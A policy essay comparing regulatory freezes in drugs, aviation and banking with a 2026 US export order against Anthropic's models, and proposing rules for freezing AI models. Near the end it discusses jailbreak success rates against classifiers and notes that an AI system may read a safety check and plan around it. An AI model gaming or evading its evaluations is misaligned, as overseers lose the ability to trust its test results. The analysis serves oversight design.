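Vanda Pharmaceuticals wanted patients with gastroparesis, a chronic stomach disorder, to take its drug tradipitant for a year. The FDA had allowed trials of up to three months. In December 2018 it put the longer trial on partial hold until Vanda had tested the drug for nine months in an animal other than a rodent, which in practice meant dogs. Vanda sued in February 2019, claiming that the FDA had given no adequate scientific reason and had treated a non-binding guideline as binding.

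Just over a week later, the FDA asked the court to return the case so that it could explain its decision properly. In its long response, the FDA pointed to signs of harm in the existing three-month dog studies and explained why nine months was the scientific minimum, according to the court's opinion (*Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, on FindLaw). Vanda objected that the agency had invented these reasons after the lawsuit began. Judge John Bates disagreed, because FDA staff had discussed the same dog studies before Vanda sued. When a court returns a case, an agency may expand on its original reasons but may not replace them with new ones.

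According to *Court Sides With FDA in Vanda Clinical Hold Suit* (Mezher, 2020), Bates ruled for the FDA on 31 January 2020. He considered only whether the evidence in the FDA's files permitted its decision, not whether nine months was the right length for the study. Courts are "at their most deferential" on questions at the frontiers of science because judges are poorly placed to choose between two reasonable readings of a toxicology study. The FDA's rules also require only "adequate information", so the agency decides how much is enough. Vanda showed that an FDA official had read one of the studies differently in 2005, but Bates held that disagreement among staff doesn't invalidate the agency's final decision.

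He also faulted Vanda for not using the FDA's own process. The company could have sent the agency its additional studies with a written request to lift the hold, and the FDA would have had to answer within 30 days. Vanda called this "redundant and pointless". The company may have been right about the likely answer, but a request would have put its evidence in the file that the court reviewed.

By suing, Vanda got the full explanation it had lacked, but that explanation then helped the FDA win. Challenges to an agency's reasoning commonly carry this risk, because the agency can often improve the reasoning and keep the order.

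### One hold lifted and another back in court

A separate partial hold limited Vanda's testing of tradipitant for motion sickness to 90 doses. Under an agreement announced in October (Vanda Pharmaceuticals, 2025), the FDA promised to review the hold again by 26 November, and Vanda agreed to drop a lawsuit over it. The FDA lifted the hold on 4 December, eight days late. Vanda Pharmaceuticals' *FDA Lifts Partial Clinical Hold on Tradipitant for Motion Sickness* (2025) reports that the agency had accepted the company's view of motion sickness as a short-lived reaction. Patients would take the drug only when needed, so Vanda did not have to run another long study in dogs.

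Vanda had gained some bargaining power from a case about a different drug. In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, ruled that the FDA had wrongly refused Vanda a hearing on its jet lag treatment. Arnold & Porter's *Lessons From Vanda v. FDA* (2025) explains that the court rejected many of Vanda's arguments but found that its experts had raised a genuine dispute of fact. The ruling entitled Vanda only to a hearing, which is due to begin on 14 December. The FDA reviewed the drug again and declined to approve it in January 2026.

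The dispute over gastroparesis, the subject of the 2020 ruling, continued in April 2026, when Vanda Pharmaceuticals sued over a partial hold on a 52-week study. The FDA had again cited the missing nine-month animal test, along with its refusal to approve the drug for gastroparesis. Vanda argues in its second-quarter 2026 report that a newer law, the FDA Modernization Act 2.0, allows alternatives to animal testing. The lawsuit was still pending at the time of that report, more than seven years after the first hold.

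### Foreign airlines and the DC-10

On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago after an engine tore loose from the wing, killing all 271 people on board. A passenger group soon went to court to force the FAA to ground the DC-10, and foreign airlines later sued the agency for banning their DC-10s.

The FAA first grounded US DC-10s until airlines had completed the inspections it ordered. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, then grounded only the aircraft on which mechanics had used a forklift to remove the engine and its mounting together. He grounded every US-registered DC-10 at 2:20 a.m. on 6 June, after the FAA confirmed that the first inspections had missed cracks in two aircraft. The lawsuit may have added to the pressure, but the new cracks are enough to explain the decision.

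A regulator's failure to impose a freeze is generally harder to challenge in court than a freeze itself. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action, which is often all that a member of the public who fears a product has to contest.

Later on 6 June, Bond also barred foreign-registered DC-10s from US airspace. European authorities agreed on their own inspection programme, and Britain allowed its DC-10s to fly again on 19 June. The FAA kept them out of the United States for another 24 days. British Caledonian Airways petitioned the D.C. Circuit on 27 June, and Balair, Lufthansa and Swissair followed on 11 July.

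The airlines won. In *British Caledonian Airways Limited v. Langhorne Bond*, Robb (1981) wrote for the court that the ban had violated the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under Article 33, a country must accept the airworthiness certificates of the country where an aircraft is registered, unless that country's requirements fall below international minimum standards. Bond had never claimed that they did. The government's lawyers said they were holding that claim in reserve, but Robb refused to accept a justification that the FAA had not given when it acted.

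The government also relied on Article 9, which lets a country close its airspace in an emergency. Robb read this as covering dangers on the ground that threaten all aircraft, not doubts about one type.

Robb could rule against the FAA without deciding whether the DC-10 was safe. In his words, the question did "not entail examination of technical materials at all". Vanda had asked a judge to reject an agency's scientific judgement, while the airlines challenged the FAA's legal power to disregard foreign certificates. A challenge to an agency's legal power is much easier for a court to accept.

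The ruling could also have mattered in 2019, when the FAA again barred foreign aircraft of a type it suspected was unsafe, the 737 MAX. Most of the world's regulators had already grounded it, so foreign airlines had little reason to sue.

### Rulings that come too late

Bond had lifted the foreign ban on 13 July 1979, 37 days after imposing it and long before the court ruled. The government argued that the case was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide.

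American courts may still review an expired order if it was too short to litigate fully and the same party can reasonably expect to face it again. Robb found that the foreign airlines met both conditions, because the FAA still claimed the power to ignore their certificates. He cited a case in which the Supreme Court had reviewed a series of expired 10-day suspensions of trading in a company's shares. The airlines therefore got their ruling, but it could not restore the flights they had lost. They hoped to claim damages elsewhere, and Robb expressed no view on whether they could.

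The State Department had a policy of refusing US Ordnance's applications to export defence equipment, but announced the end of that policy during the company's appeal. In *United States Ordnance, Inc. v. Department of State* (2007), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the appeal because it found no reasonable expectation that the department would repeat its actions. The court also vacated the lower court's decision, so the case left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general law on how federal agencies make decisions and how courts review them, applies to refusals of such licences.

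Most freezes end before ordinary litigation could resolve a challenge to them. Vanda's first case took 360 days from filing to ruling. The average announced hold on a gene or cell therapy lasted about 189 days, the ban on foreign DC-10s lasted 37 days, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic lasted 18 days. Among the American freezes of known length discussed in earlier sections, the 20-month grounding of the 737 MAX is the clearest example of one that would have outlasted a case that long.

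A judge can suspend an order while the case continues, but Robb acknowledged that courts usually decline to grant emergency relief. The challenger generally has to show that it will probably win and that, without a suspension, it will suffer harm that money can't repair. When the order concerns safety, the judge also has to consider what might happen if the regulator is right, and few judges would want to return an aircraft to service after a few days of reading legal papers.

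### Ten days to contest a bank order

Banks can go to court sooner to challenge one kind of order. Under section 1818(c) of title 12 of the U.S. Code, a regulator that has brought formal charges against a bank can also issue a temporary order to stop a practice immediately. The regulator must find that the practice is likely to cause serious harm before the case ends, such as insolvency or a large loss of assets. The bank then has 10 days to ask a federal district court to set aside, limit or suspend the order until the regulator's proceedings end.

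A bank that receives an order on 1 March has until 11 March to challenge it in court. If the bank misses that deadline, the order can stay in force throughout the agency's proceedings. The deadline is tight, but the bank starts with a notice of charges that sets out the alleged facts. The court can limit the order without cancelling it, for example by letting the bank keep serving existing customers.

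The FDIC's pause letters on crypto were only requests, so the banks that received them could not challenge them this way. The ban on new business for undercapitalised banks is also hard to fight in court, because the statute imposes it automatically.

### Lawsuits for records

People who cannot get an order reversed may still be able to learn why it was issued. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. Agencies may withhold certain material, including confidential business information and classified documents.

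The passenger group Flyers Rights sued the FAA for technical records on Boeing's repairs to the 737 MAX. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit let the FAA withhold them as Boeing's confidential commercial information. The FAA had ended the grounding more than two years earlier, so a win would have come too late to inform the public debate over whether the aircraft should fly again.

The suit over the FDIC's pause letters was more successful. History Associates, a research firm working for Coinbase, sued the FDIC in 2024, and the agency released the letters with long passages blacked out. The judge criticised the redactions and made the agency redo them. The records showed what the FDIC had asked of banks and helped critics press for a change of policy, but they did not give any bank permission to enter the crypto business.

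Records can also help in a later challenge. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Vanda filed 18 such lawsuits against the FDA. Among other records, it requested those of cases in which the agency had waived the nine-month animal study for other companies. If the FDA had excused similar drugs without a good reason, Vanda could argue that its own treatment was arbitrary, and a judge could rule on that claim without interpreting the toxicology. By mid-2026, nine of the suits had ended in the company's favour and nine were still open.

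### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The June 2026 order against Anthropic raised a legal question like the one the airlines won on in 1981. The Commerce Department can require a licence for exports, but Fable 5 ran on servers Anthropic controlled, and users received only its answers. If providing those answers is not an export, the department had no power to stop Anthropic from doing so, however dangerous the model was.

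Lutnick's letter cited two provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations covers military-intelligence use by certain countries, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision settles whether using a hosted model counts as an export.

The deemed export rule covers a foreign user inside the United States only if technology or source code is "released" to them. According to the Harvard Law Review, the department interpreted this narrowly in 2016, explaining that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one because it doesn't reveal the underlying technology. Someone who uses Fable 5 never sees its weights, design or source code.

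The department had taken a similar view of ordinary cloud software used abroad. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department treated remote use of software as outside export controls if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the department's website in June. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to bring remote access under export controls. The bill suggests that many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it, although Congress sometimes passes a law to remove doubt.

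The department's case is stronger for other parts of the technology. Rozenshtein considers the weights the clearest fit, because they are the technology itself. A control on the weights could cover foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly, but it would not apply to ordinary users.

The department could instead treat some of the model's answers as technology. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, and working instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. Because the user receives the answers, this approach also avoids the problem of release. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, without naming the controlled items or limiting the order to dangerous answers. To defend such a broad ban, the department would probably have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably separate dangerous answers from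 the rest. The dispute would then again depend on how serious Amazon's jailbreak was, and a court might well defer to the government on that question.

Another argument for the department is that heavy use can amount to copying. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. In reply, Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes do this, yet the rule on deemed exports expressly excludes object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat every use of Fable 5 as one. A control on users who send suspiciously large numbers of questions would fit the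 danger much better.

The challengers had the better argument about ordinary users under the rules in force in June. The department could have strengthened its position by changing those rules openly. Mayer Brown suggests that it could publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, based on technical thresholds that all developers could read.

A court might also have objected that the letter covered every foreign person, although section 744.22 concerns only listed countries. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used is-informed letters to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. Extending one to all foreign nationals had no precedent. But limiting the order to nationals of the listed countries might not have made the models available again,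 because Anthropic could not reliably identify those users either.

### The objection based on free speech

US export regulations exempt certain published software, and a sanctions law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials" such as books and films. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, argued in court that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials. But that protection is in the sanctions law, and Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act. Harvard Law Review notes that the sanctions law might reach cloud services more easily, but using it would have exposed the government to Legion's argument.

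The exemption for published software makes the department's position harder to defend. If letting people use Fable 5 released the technology behind it, Anthropic had already been releasing that technology to the general public for three days, so the exemption might apply. The government could reply that customers received a service, not a copy of the software, but that would come close to conceding that use is not an export.

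A challenger could also rely directly on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export rules for encryption, a federal appeals court held that source code can be protected speech. A model's written answers look more like speech than source code does. But the government could argue that it was restricting the ability to break into computers, and judges often allow limits on speech for strong security reasons. The objection would be strongest for an American customer who lost access to harmless answers. However, Lutnick's letter did not forbid Anthropic from serving such customers, and the government could blame their loss on the company's decision to shut down for everyone.

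### What the export statute leaves for a court

Before arguing any of this, a challenger would have had to find a legal basis for going to court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the APA. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code provides that these functions "shall not be subject to" the APA's rules on public notice and formal proceedings or its sections on judicial review, except in certain penalty cases.

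Section 4821 removes the usual ground for challenging an agency, that its decision was arbitrary or lacked evidence. Vanda was able to make that claim against the FDA, though it lost. The section may also weaken a challenge to how the department interprets "export". In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, but it based that instruction on an APA section that the export statute excludes.

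A challenger could probably still claim that an order violated free speech or the right to fair procedure, because courts are reluctant to assume that Congress has barred constitutional claims. It could also claim that the department had acted outside its legal powers, but in 2025 the Supreme Court limited such claims to cases where an agency has gone beyond its authority and violated a specific prohibition in a statute. Showing that the department's reading of "export" is doubtful might not be enough.

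A stronger challenge might rest on the interagency and public-notice process that four Members of Congress asked Lutnick about in June. If the statute required that process and the department skipped it, a challenger could cite a specific violation. The department might answer that its separate power over military-intelligence risks authorized the letter on its own.

The department also allows internal appeals under *15 CFR Part 756*, which go to the Under Secretary who runs its export-control bureau, the Bureau of Industry and Security. Lutnick had signed the letter himself, so Anthropic would have been asking a subordinate to overrule his superior.

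The choice of court has also caused trouble. After the department penalised Micei International under older export rules, it told the company to seek review directly in the D.C. Circuit. Judge Griffith held that the case belonged in a district court and transferred it there. A similar transfer could take too long for a company trying to overturn an order within days.

### A customer's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, which makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued over the June order on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington. Anthropic itself did not sue. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion is based in San Jose but that some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. Lutnick's letter therefore affected its staff directly, so the company was better placed to sue than a customer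 whose users were all American.

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek an injunction in the meantime. It described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", arguing that a company that falls behind in AI can't catch up. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and accused the government of exceeding the export statute, the sanctions law and the APA. Section 4821 would have seriously hindered the APA claim. The government could also have questioned the urgency, since Legion could still use Anthropic's older models.

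Lutnick lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of the firm's lawyers says the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Legion later dropped the case, and no judge decided that question.

Legion might have been able to continue its case, because eighteen days is too short to litigate an order fully and Lutnick had reserved the right to impose the licence requirement again. That resembles the FAA's position in 1981 more than the State Department's in 2007. In his letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for exports or deemed exports of the models. He did not concede that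 use of a hosted model had never been an export. But Legion had its service back and, as a small company, had little reason to pay for a test case that would mainly benefit others.

Anthropic had its own reasons to stay out of court. It was negotiating with the officials who could restore its models, and it publicly thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. It had been less conciliatory towards the Pentagon, suing over the supply chain label. In that case the government had to submit its administrative record, the file of evidence and reasoning behind its decision. The judge called that record "slim" in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government never had to show a court its record for the June order.

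Congress applied pressure on a similar timescale to the talks. Six days after the order, the four House members sent Lutnick 12 questions and offered to hold a classified discussion. They could ask about technical evidence without first overcoming section 4821. But their letter did not oblige him to lift the order, and legislators would need a subpoena or a new law to compel the department to act. Hearings can also make officials defend a decision while it still matters. Time reports that in 1979 a House subcommittee planned to question Bond about the DC-10 within days of his final grounding order.

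### What a challenger can win

The best realistic result depends on the field, because each one gives courts different powers and agencies different duties.

| Field | More realistic gains | Harder to win |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A ruling that the FAA exceeded its legal powers, or changes to the order | Reversal of the FAA's view that an aircraft is unsafe |
| Drug trials | A full written explanation, and an answer within 30 days of a complete response | A court order restarting the trial |
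| Banks under a temporary order | A court order limiting or suspending it, if the bank applies within 10 days | Quick relief from an informal request |
| AI models under an export order | A narrower order through negotiation | Written reasons, a deadline or reversal through the courts |

Anthropic obtained a narrower order through negotiation rather than in court. In the letter of 26 June that restored Mythos 5 to selected partners, Lutnick wrote that the company's engagement had "yielded significant progress", Axios reports. Negotiation was faster than any of the court cases, but Anthropic made commitments about future models, and Lutnick kept the power to impose the controls again. A court that found the order unlawful would have restored both models without conditions.

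## Which parts of the precedents suit AI models

Regulators in each field answer the five questions differently, and their freezes have lasted from 18 days to 20 months.

| | Boeing 737 MAX | Clinical holds | US banks short of capital | IT bans on banks in India and Singapore | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders it | Acting head of the FAA | Usually the director of the FDA division reviewing the drug | Congress, through the statute | Central bank | Commerce Secretary |
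| Evidence | Signs that two crashes had a common cause | Unreasonable risk, or too little information to judge it | Capital below a fixed minimum | Repeated outages and poor inspections or reviews | A reported jailbreak and an unpublished evaluation |
| What it stops | Flights by the type | A trial, or part of one | New lines of business | New customers, services or software changes | Access for foreign nationals, and in practice for everyone |
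| What ends it | A public list of repairs | FDA permission, after the sponsor answers every deficiency | Capital back above the minimum | Repairs that satisfy the regulator, or a set date | The department's agreement |
| Who can review it | Federal appeals court | The FDA itself, then a court | Courts have little to review | Mainly the regulator itself | The department itself, and courts on narrow grounds |
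| How long it lasted | 20 months | About 6 months on average, for announced holds | Until capital recovers | 6 to 15 months | 18 days |

The June order was the shortest, but its conditions were the vaguest. Whether it was reasonable depends on how much harm each extra day prevented and how much loss it caused, not on the order's length alone.

### Deciding whether to keep a freeze for another day

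A simple rule is to keep a freeze for another day while

p × H > C

The probability that the defect is serious is p. H is the harm that the freeze would prevent that day if the defect is serious, and C is what the day costs the users who lose the product and the developer who can't sell it. H and C have to be in the same unit, so officials must put a money value on deaths and injuries, as US agencies already do when they assess safety rules.

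Suppose officials freeze a hosted model after someone reports a new jailbreak. The numbers here are invented. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the jailbreak is serious. If it is, attackers would do $50 million of damage each day the model stayed online. The freeze costs users and the developer $3 million a day. Another day of it prevents 0.10 × $50 million = $5 million of expected harm, so officials should keep it. A week later, testers have failed to get anything dangerous out of the model, and the chance has fallen to 4%. Another day now prevents only $2 million of expected harm, so officials should lift the freeze.

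In practice, officials will seldom know p this precisely. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) lists "Knightian uncertainty", meaning risks whose probability nobody can calculate, among the reasons why drug-style approval fits frontier AI badly. But officials can use the costs to calculate the value of p at which the freeze breaks even, which in the example is 3 ÷ 50, or 6%. They then only have to judge whether the jailbreak is more likely than that to be serious, which is easier than choosing an exact figure.

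Rival models reduce H. If attackers could do 80% of the same damage with other companies' models, a freeze would prevent at most $10 million of harm a day. With a 10% chance that the jailbreak is serious, the expected benefit would be at most $1 million a day. Honest users could switch too, so C might fall to $2 million a day, but that would still exceed the benefit. Anthropic's defence in June followed this logic, which only counts against freezing one model by itself. If officials could freeze all the equivalent models together, H would return to $50 million, and C would also rise because users would have no equivalent model to switch to.

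The daily rule also works only if officials can reverse their decision the next day. They can't reverse the publication of a model's weights, so they have to compare the total expected harm from publishing with the total cost of waiting. Suppose a model whose weights are about to be published has a 2% chance of a serious defect, and a ten-day test would show whether it has one. If it does, the downloaded copies would eventually do $2 billion of damage. Waiting ten days at $3 million a day costs $30 million and prevents 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million of expected harm, so the test is worth the delay. For the hosted model, a 2% chance would justify spending only $1 million a day on a freeze, so officials should leave it online while they test it.

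Some harm from hosted models is permanent too. An attacker who obtains working exploit code keeps it after the model is shut down, so H must include all the later damage that one day of access makes possible.

Officials may have a reason to underestimate C. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that people blame the FDA when a drug has an unexpected effect, but not when a useful drug arrives late. Its main example is the beta blocker propranolol, which the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe. The agency didn't approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. This bias is probably weaker for an AI model already on sale, because users notice immediately when they lose it, as the protests against the June order showed. Users wouldn't have missed Fable 5 in the same way if the government had stopped it before launch.

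The FRONTIER Act, in the text from Rep. Trahan's office, contains a similar test for the auditors of the largest developers. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. The section on emergency orders doesn't mention benefits. This omission would matter a great deal if a Secretary stretched the definition to cover lesser risks, but little if the danger were a catastrophe, since H would then be enormous.

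### Approving every model or freezing one

Much of the published debate is about approval before release, which goes further than a freeze. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release that does not meet high safety standards. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory review of frontier models by CAISI or licensed private auditors, and wants any block on a model to be as temporary and reversible as possible.

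Opponents mostly object to the delay. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) notes that the FAA's safety reviews of new aircraft take five to nine years. *Out of Control* cites 10 to 15 years for a typical drug, though that figure runs from discovery to registration and includes the company's own research. Both figures are good reasons not to copy the full approval process, but they don't show how long a freeze would last.

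A freeze also affects far fewer products than a review of every model would. Suppose, for illustration, that developers release 20 frontier models in a year. Reviewing each for 30 days would cause 600 days of delay in total, while freezing two for 45 days each would cause 90.

But a freeze helps only if somebody finds the defect in time. Americans for Responsible Innovation criticises the FRONTIER Act for letting developers decide whether to release a high-risk model, since they have a strong incentive to release it. Sexton objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide before launch whether to block a model. Government testing before release would reduce this problem even if the testers had no veto, but CAISI would need more money for that testing. Sexton puts its budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year.

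The constitutionality of approval rules for AI models is also disputed. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that rules modelled on those of the FAA, the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would be legally sound. *Out of Control* argues that drug-style approval of tools that generate speech looks like an unconstitutional prior restraint (censorship before publication). A freeze based on a model's demonstrated ability to break into computers would probably be easier to defend than a review of every model, because the government could point to a specific danger.

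### Safeguards and faulty parts

Boeing could change the software that had caused two crashes, and the FAA could check that the new version no longer behaved the same way, but AI developers have no comparable fix for jailbreaks in general. Reddie warns that rules requiring a model nobody can jailbreak might rule out useful frontier models altogether.

Regulators in the older fields accept some remaining risk. The FDA let Intellia's trials of nex-z resume with closer monitoring and no change to the drug. Aviation engineers design planes so that the most catastrophic failures have about a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring per flight hour, a standard that *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) attributes to expert consensus. An order against an AI model could likewise require a set level of resistance to attack instead of perfect safety.

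That resistance is harder to measure than the reliability of a part, because attackers search for weak points and try again. Suppose a classifier blocks 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, although a determined attacker can open another account. Regulators therefore need to test how quickly the developer notices repeated attempts, as well as how often the classifier blocks them.

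Developers also need to hear about new jailbreak techniques quickly. Anthropic has launched a programme for outside researchers to report possible jailbreaks of Fable 5 and is setting up a team to monitor the reports around the clock.

### Hosted models and published weights

A developer can switch off a hosted model faster than airlines can ground a fleet, and can also restrict it more precisely. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), an early proposal, recommended that developers build the ability to quickly cut off particular functions or users. In June, a restriction on one function would have spared Anthropic having to check users' nationality.

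Such a restriction usually relies on a classifier, and a jailbreak may have just shown that the classifier doesn't work. Until the developer improves the classifier, it may be safer to limit access to users the developer knows and trusts, as the Commerce Department did with Mythos 5.

Published weights are a much worse fit for the aviation precedent. An order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who had notice of the order and acted together with them. It would probably not cover someone who had already downloaded the weights and ran them independently, and even if it did, officials might never find that person.

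The 30-day wait before a new drug trial is the better precedent for releasing model weights. Officials would have a short period to test a model and object before the developer published it. Delay hurts universities and small companies more than large developers with other income, so the wait should apply only to models capable enough to do serious harm.

### The short life of a model

According to Out of Control, AI models are often released and retired within 10 to 15 months. On that estimate, a freeze as long as the MAX grounding would outlast one model's commercial life and possibly a second. Developers also release new models before they retire old ones, so a frozen model would have several newer competitors when the freeze ended.

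But the 20 months were spent redesigning and recertifying an airliner. The 2024 grounding, which required inspections but no redesign, lasted less than three weeks. Training a new classifier can also take weeks, as it did in June. A defect in the model's own behaviour could take much longer to correct. The developer might then abandon the frozen model and fix the defect in its successor, so an order should specify whether the successor can go on sale.

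A ban like those on banks' new activities would put pressure on a developer without taking a product from its users. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) suggests a ban on releasing further models as one possible penalty for developers that fail to publish required risk reports or give outside evaluators too little time or access. The ban would last until the developer corrected the violation. Existing customers would keep their service, as they do when a bank short of capital is barred from new activities. This suits a company that has broken the rules on testing, but it does not reduce the danger from a model already in use. For extreme cases, Anthropic therefore also suggests restricting access to existing models.

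### A test for ending the freeze

No regulator has an agreed test for deciding when a frontier model is safe enough to return. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) says that what to measure in AI is "more contested than a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard". *Bounding the Black Box* adds that no major jurisdiction has set acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, and that most current standards cover a developer's procedures rather than its results. The companies' own proposals don't supply a test either. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on measuring models or setting thresholds.

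A regulator can set a test for one defect without having a general standard. The FDA has no numerical threshold for an "unreasonable" risk, yet its hold letters can list the deficiencies a sponsor must address. An order against an AI model could specify the harmful behaviour, the methods of attack testers will use, the number of attempts, the highest acceptable success rate for those attacks and the rival models used for comparison.

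Choosing the pass mark would still take judgement. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that a low threshold for intervening disrupts safe work, while a high one allows dangerous work to go ahead. The weighing rule can guide the choice, because a regulator should accept a higher success rate for attacks when the harm is small or the model is especially useful.

A developer who knows a test in advance can also easily pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Testers could keep some prompts secret to see whether a repair works beyond the known cases. This may not be enough if the model itself is the danger. *Who Can Say No?* warns that, unlike the subjects of older checks, an AI system may be able to read a check and plan around it. A flight computer doesn't plan around its inspection, so aviation regulators don't face this problem. For this kind of defect, AI regulators would need evidence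 from the model's ordinary use as well as from tests.

### Few developers and a political decision-maker

The FDA handles hundreds of clinical holds a year, so a sponsor can compare how it was treated with many other cases. Only a few companies build frontier models, and in June a cabinet member decided which of them faced an order. R Street Institute worries that future administrations could use export controls against any company they found inconvenient.

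Opponents of AI licensing share these concerns about the June order. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks FDA-style approval is a bad way to govern AI but considers the White House's informal system worse. It argues that a process set by Congress would at least require officials to publish their reasons and allow appeals. Cato is right about the value of rules, but it views the FDA too favourably. Sponsors complain that the FDA's requirements vary between divisions, and the agency generally doesn't publish hold letters.

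Anthropic's framework offers three ways to limit favouritism. The law could require the agency to ask a court to impose penalties, let it act only on listed violations, or require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The second option would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. Under that option, a report from Amazon would not have been enough for the agency to act in June unless a developer's required risk assessment or an independent evaluation had also found a significant danger. This would make a political order harder to issue but would also delay a response to a real emergency.

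Relying on private evaluators would create another conflict of interest. Sexton warns that auditors paid by AI companies could give approval without real scrutiny if lawmakers design the system badly. Americans for Responsible Innovation insists that the government must keep the authority to act when private checks fail.

Automatic triggers, which keep officials from sparing a favoured bank, could help with simple breaches by AI developers. For example, a law could bar a developer from releasing its next model if it had not filed a required report. Deciding whether a jailbreak is dangerous takes more judgement, so the best protection against favouritism there is to make officials explain their decisions and apply the same test to comparable models.

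### Clauses for a workable order

A law for AI freezes could combine parts of several precedents. The time limits suggested below are for hosted models, where repairs can be quick and officials can reverse a mistaken decision.

| Clause | Rule | Main precedent | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The head of a technical agency issues the order | FDA division directors issue clinical holds | The agency needs experts on call, and its head is less accountable to voters |
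| Evidence standard | For a first order, the agency's testers have reproduced the defect and have reason to think it serious; for a renewal, expected harm exceeds cost | The FAA acted on signs of a common cause before the investigation was complete | Some freezes will turn out to be mistakes |
| Scope | Only the functions or users that create the danger, with exemptions for testing and repair | Partial clinical holds and the FAA's special flight permits | A narrow order is easier to get around |
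| Written reasons | The developer gets them with the order, and the public gets a version without details useful to attackers | The RBI's published reasons for restricting Kotak | Even an edited version may give attackers hints |
| Deadline | The order lapses after 14 days unless the agency renews it on new findings | The fixed term of the DBS pause | A dangerous model may return because officials ran out of time |
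| Exit test | The order lists the tests and pass marks, and the agency answers a claimed repair within seven days | The FAA's 2024 inspection list and the FDA's 30-day replies | Developers may fix only what the tests cover |
| Appeal | The developer has ten days to ask a federal court to suspend or narrow the order | Temporary orders against banks | Judges must assess technical evidence quickly |

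Giving the power to a technical agency would put the decision closer to the people who test the models, although a president may still be able to dismiss the agency's head or pressure its staff. At a hearing under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order and give the developer all the information behind it. This is a useful protection, and a technical agency should have the same duty.

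The FRONTIER Act also has a sensible rule on secrecy. The Secretary could remove sensitive details from a published order but would have to describe the kind of information removed and justify removing it. Extending this rule to temporary orders would let customers know roughly why they had lost a service.

The deadline clause is the hardest to settle, because it must determine whether the freeze ends or continues if officials miss the deadline. An FDA clinical hold continues even if the agency answers late. For a hosted model, letting the freeze end is reasonable, since officials can issue another order within hours if new evidence appears. For unpublished weights, the harm from publication might be permanent, so the ban should continue until the agency decides. The developer would then need a right to ask a court to force a decision.

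A short deadline does little to limit an order if officials can keep reissuing it. The FRONTIER Act forbids a second provisional order on substantially the same facts. The same restriction would stop an agency from extending a 14-day freeze just because it had not finished its work.

Lawmakers also have to decide who must go to court. The banking rule leaves that to the company. Anthropic suggests that in an emergency the agency could act first, but the restriction would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. This would protect a company that is afraid to sue because it might harm its relationship with the government. But if the court were slow, the restriction could expire and a dangerous model could go back online, so the law would also have to give judges a deadline. The FRONTIER Act would make the court set a schedule within ten days of a lawsuit.

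Under the suggested clauses, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to challenge an order that arrived on 12 June. The order would have lapsed on 26 June unless the agency had found new grounds to renew it. Even without a renewal, the controls on Fable 5 would have ended only four days earlier than they did. The greater benefit would have been that Anthropic learned on the first day what its new classifier had to achieve.
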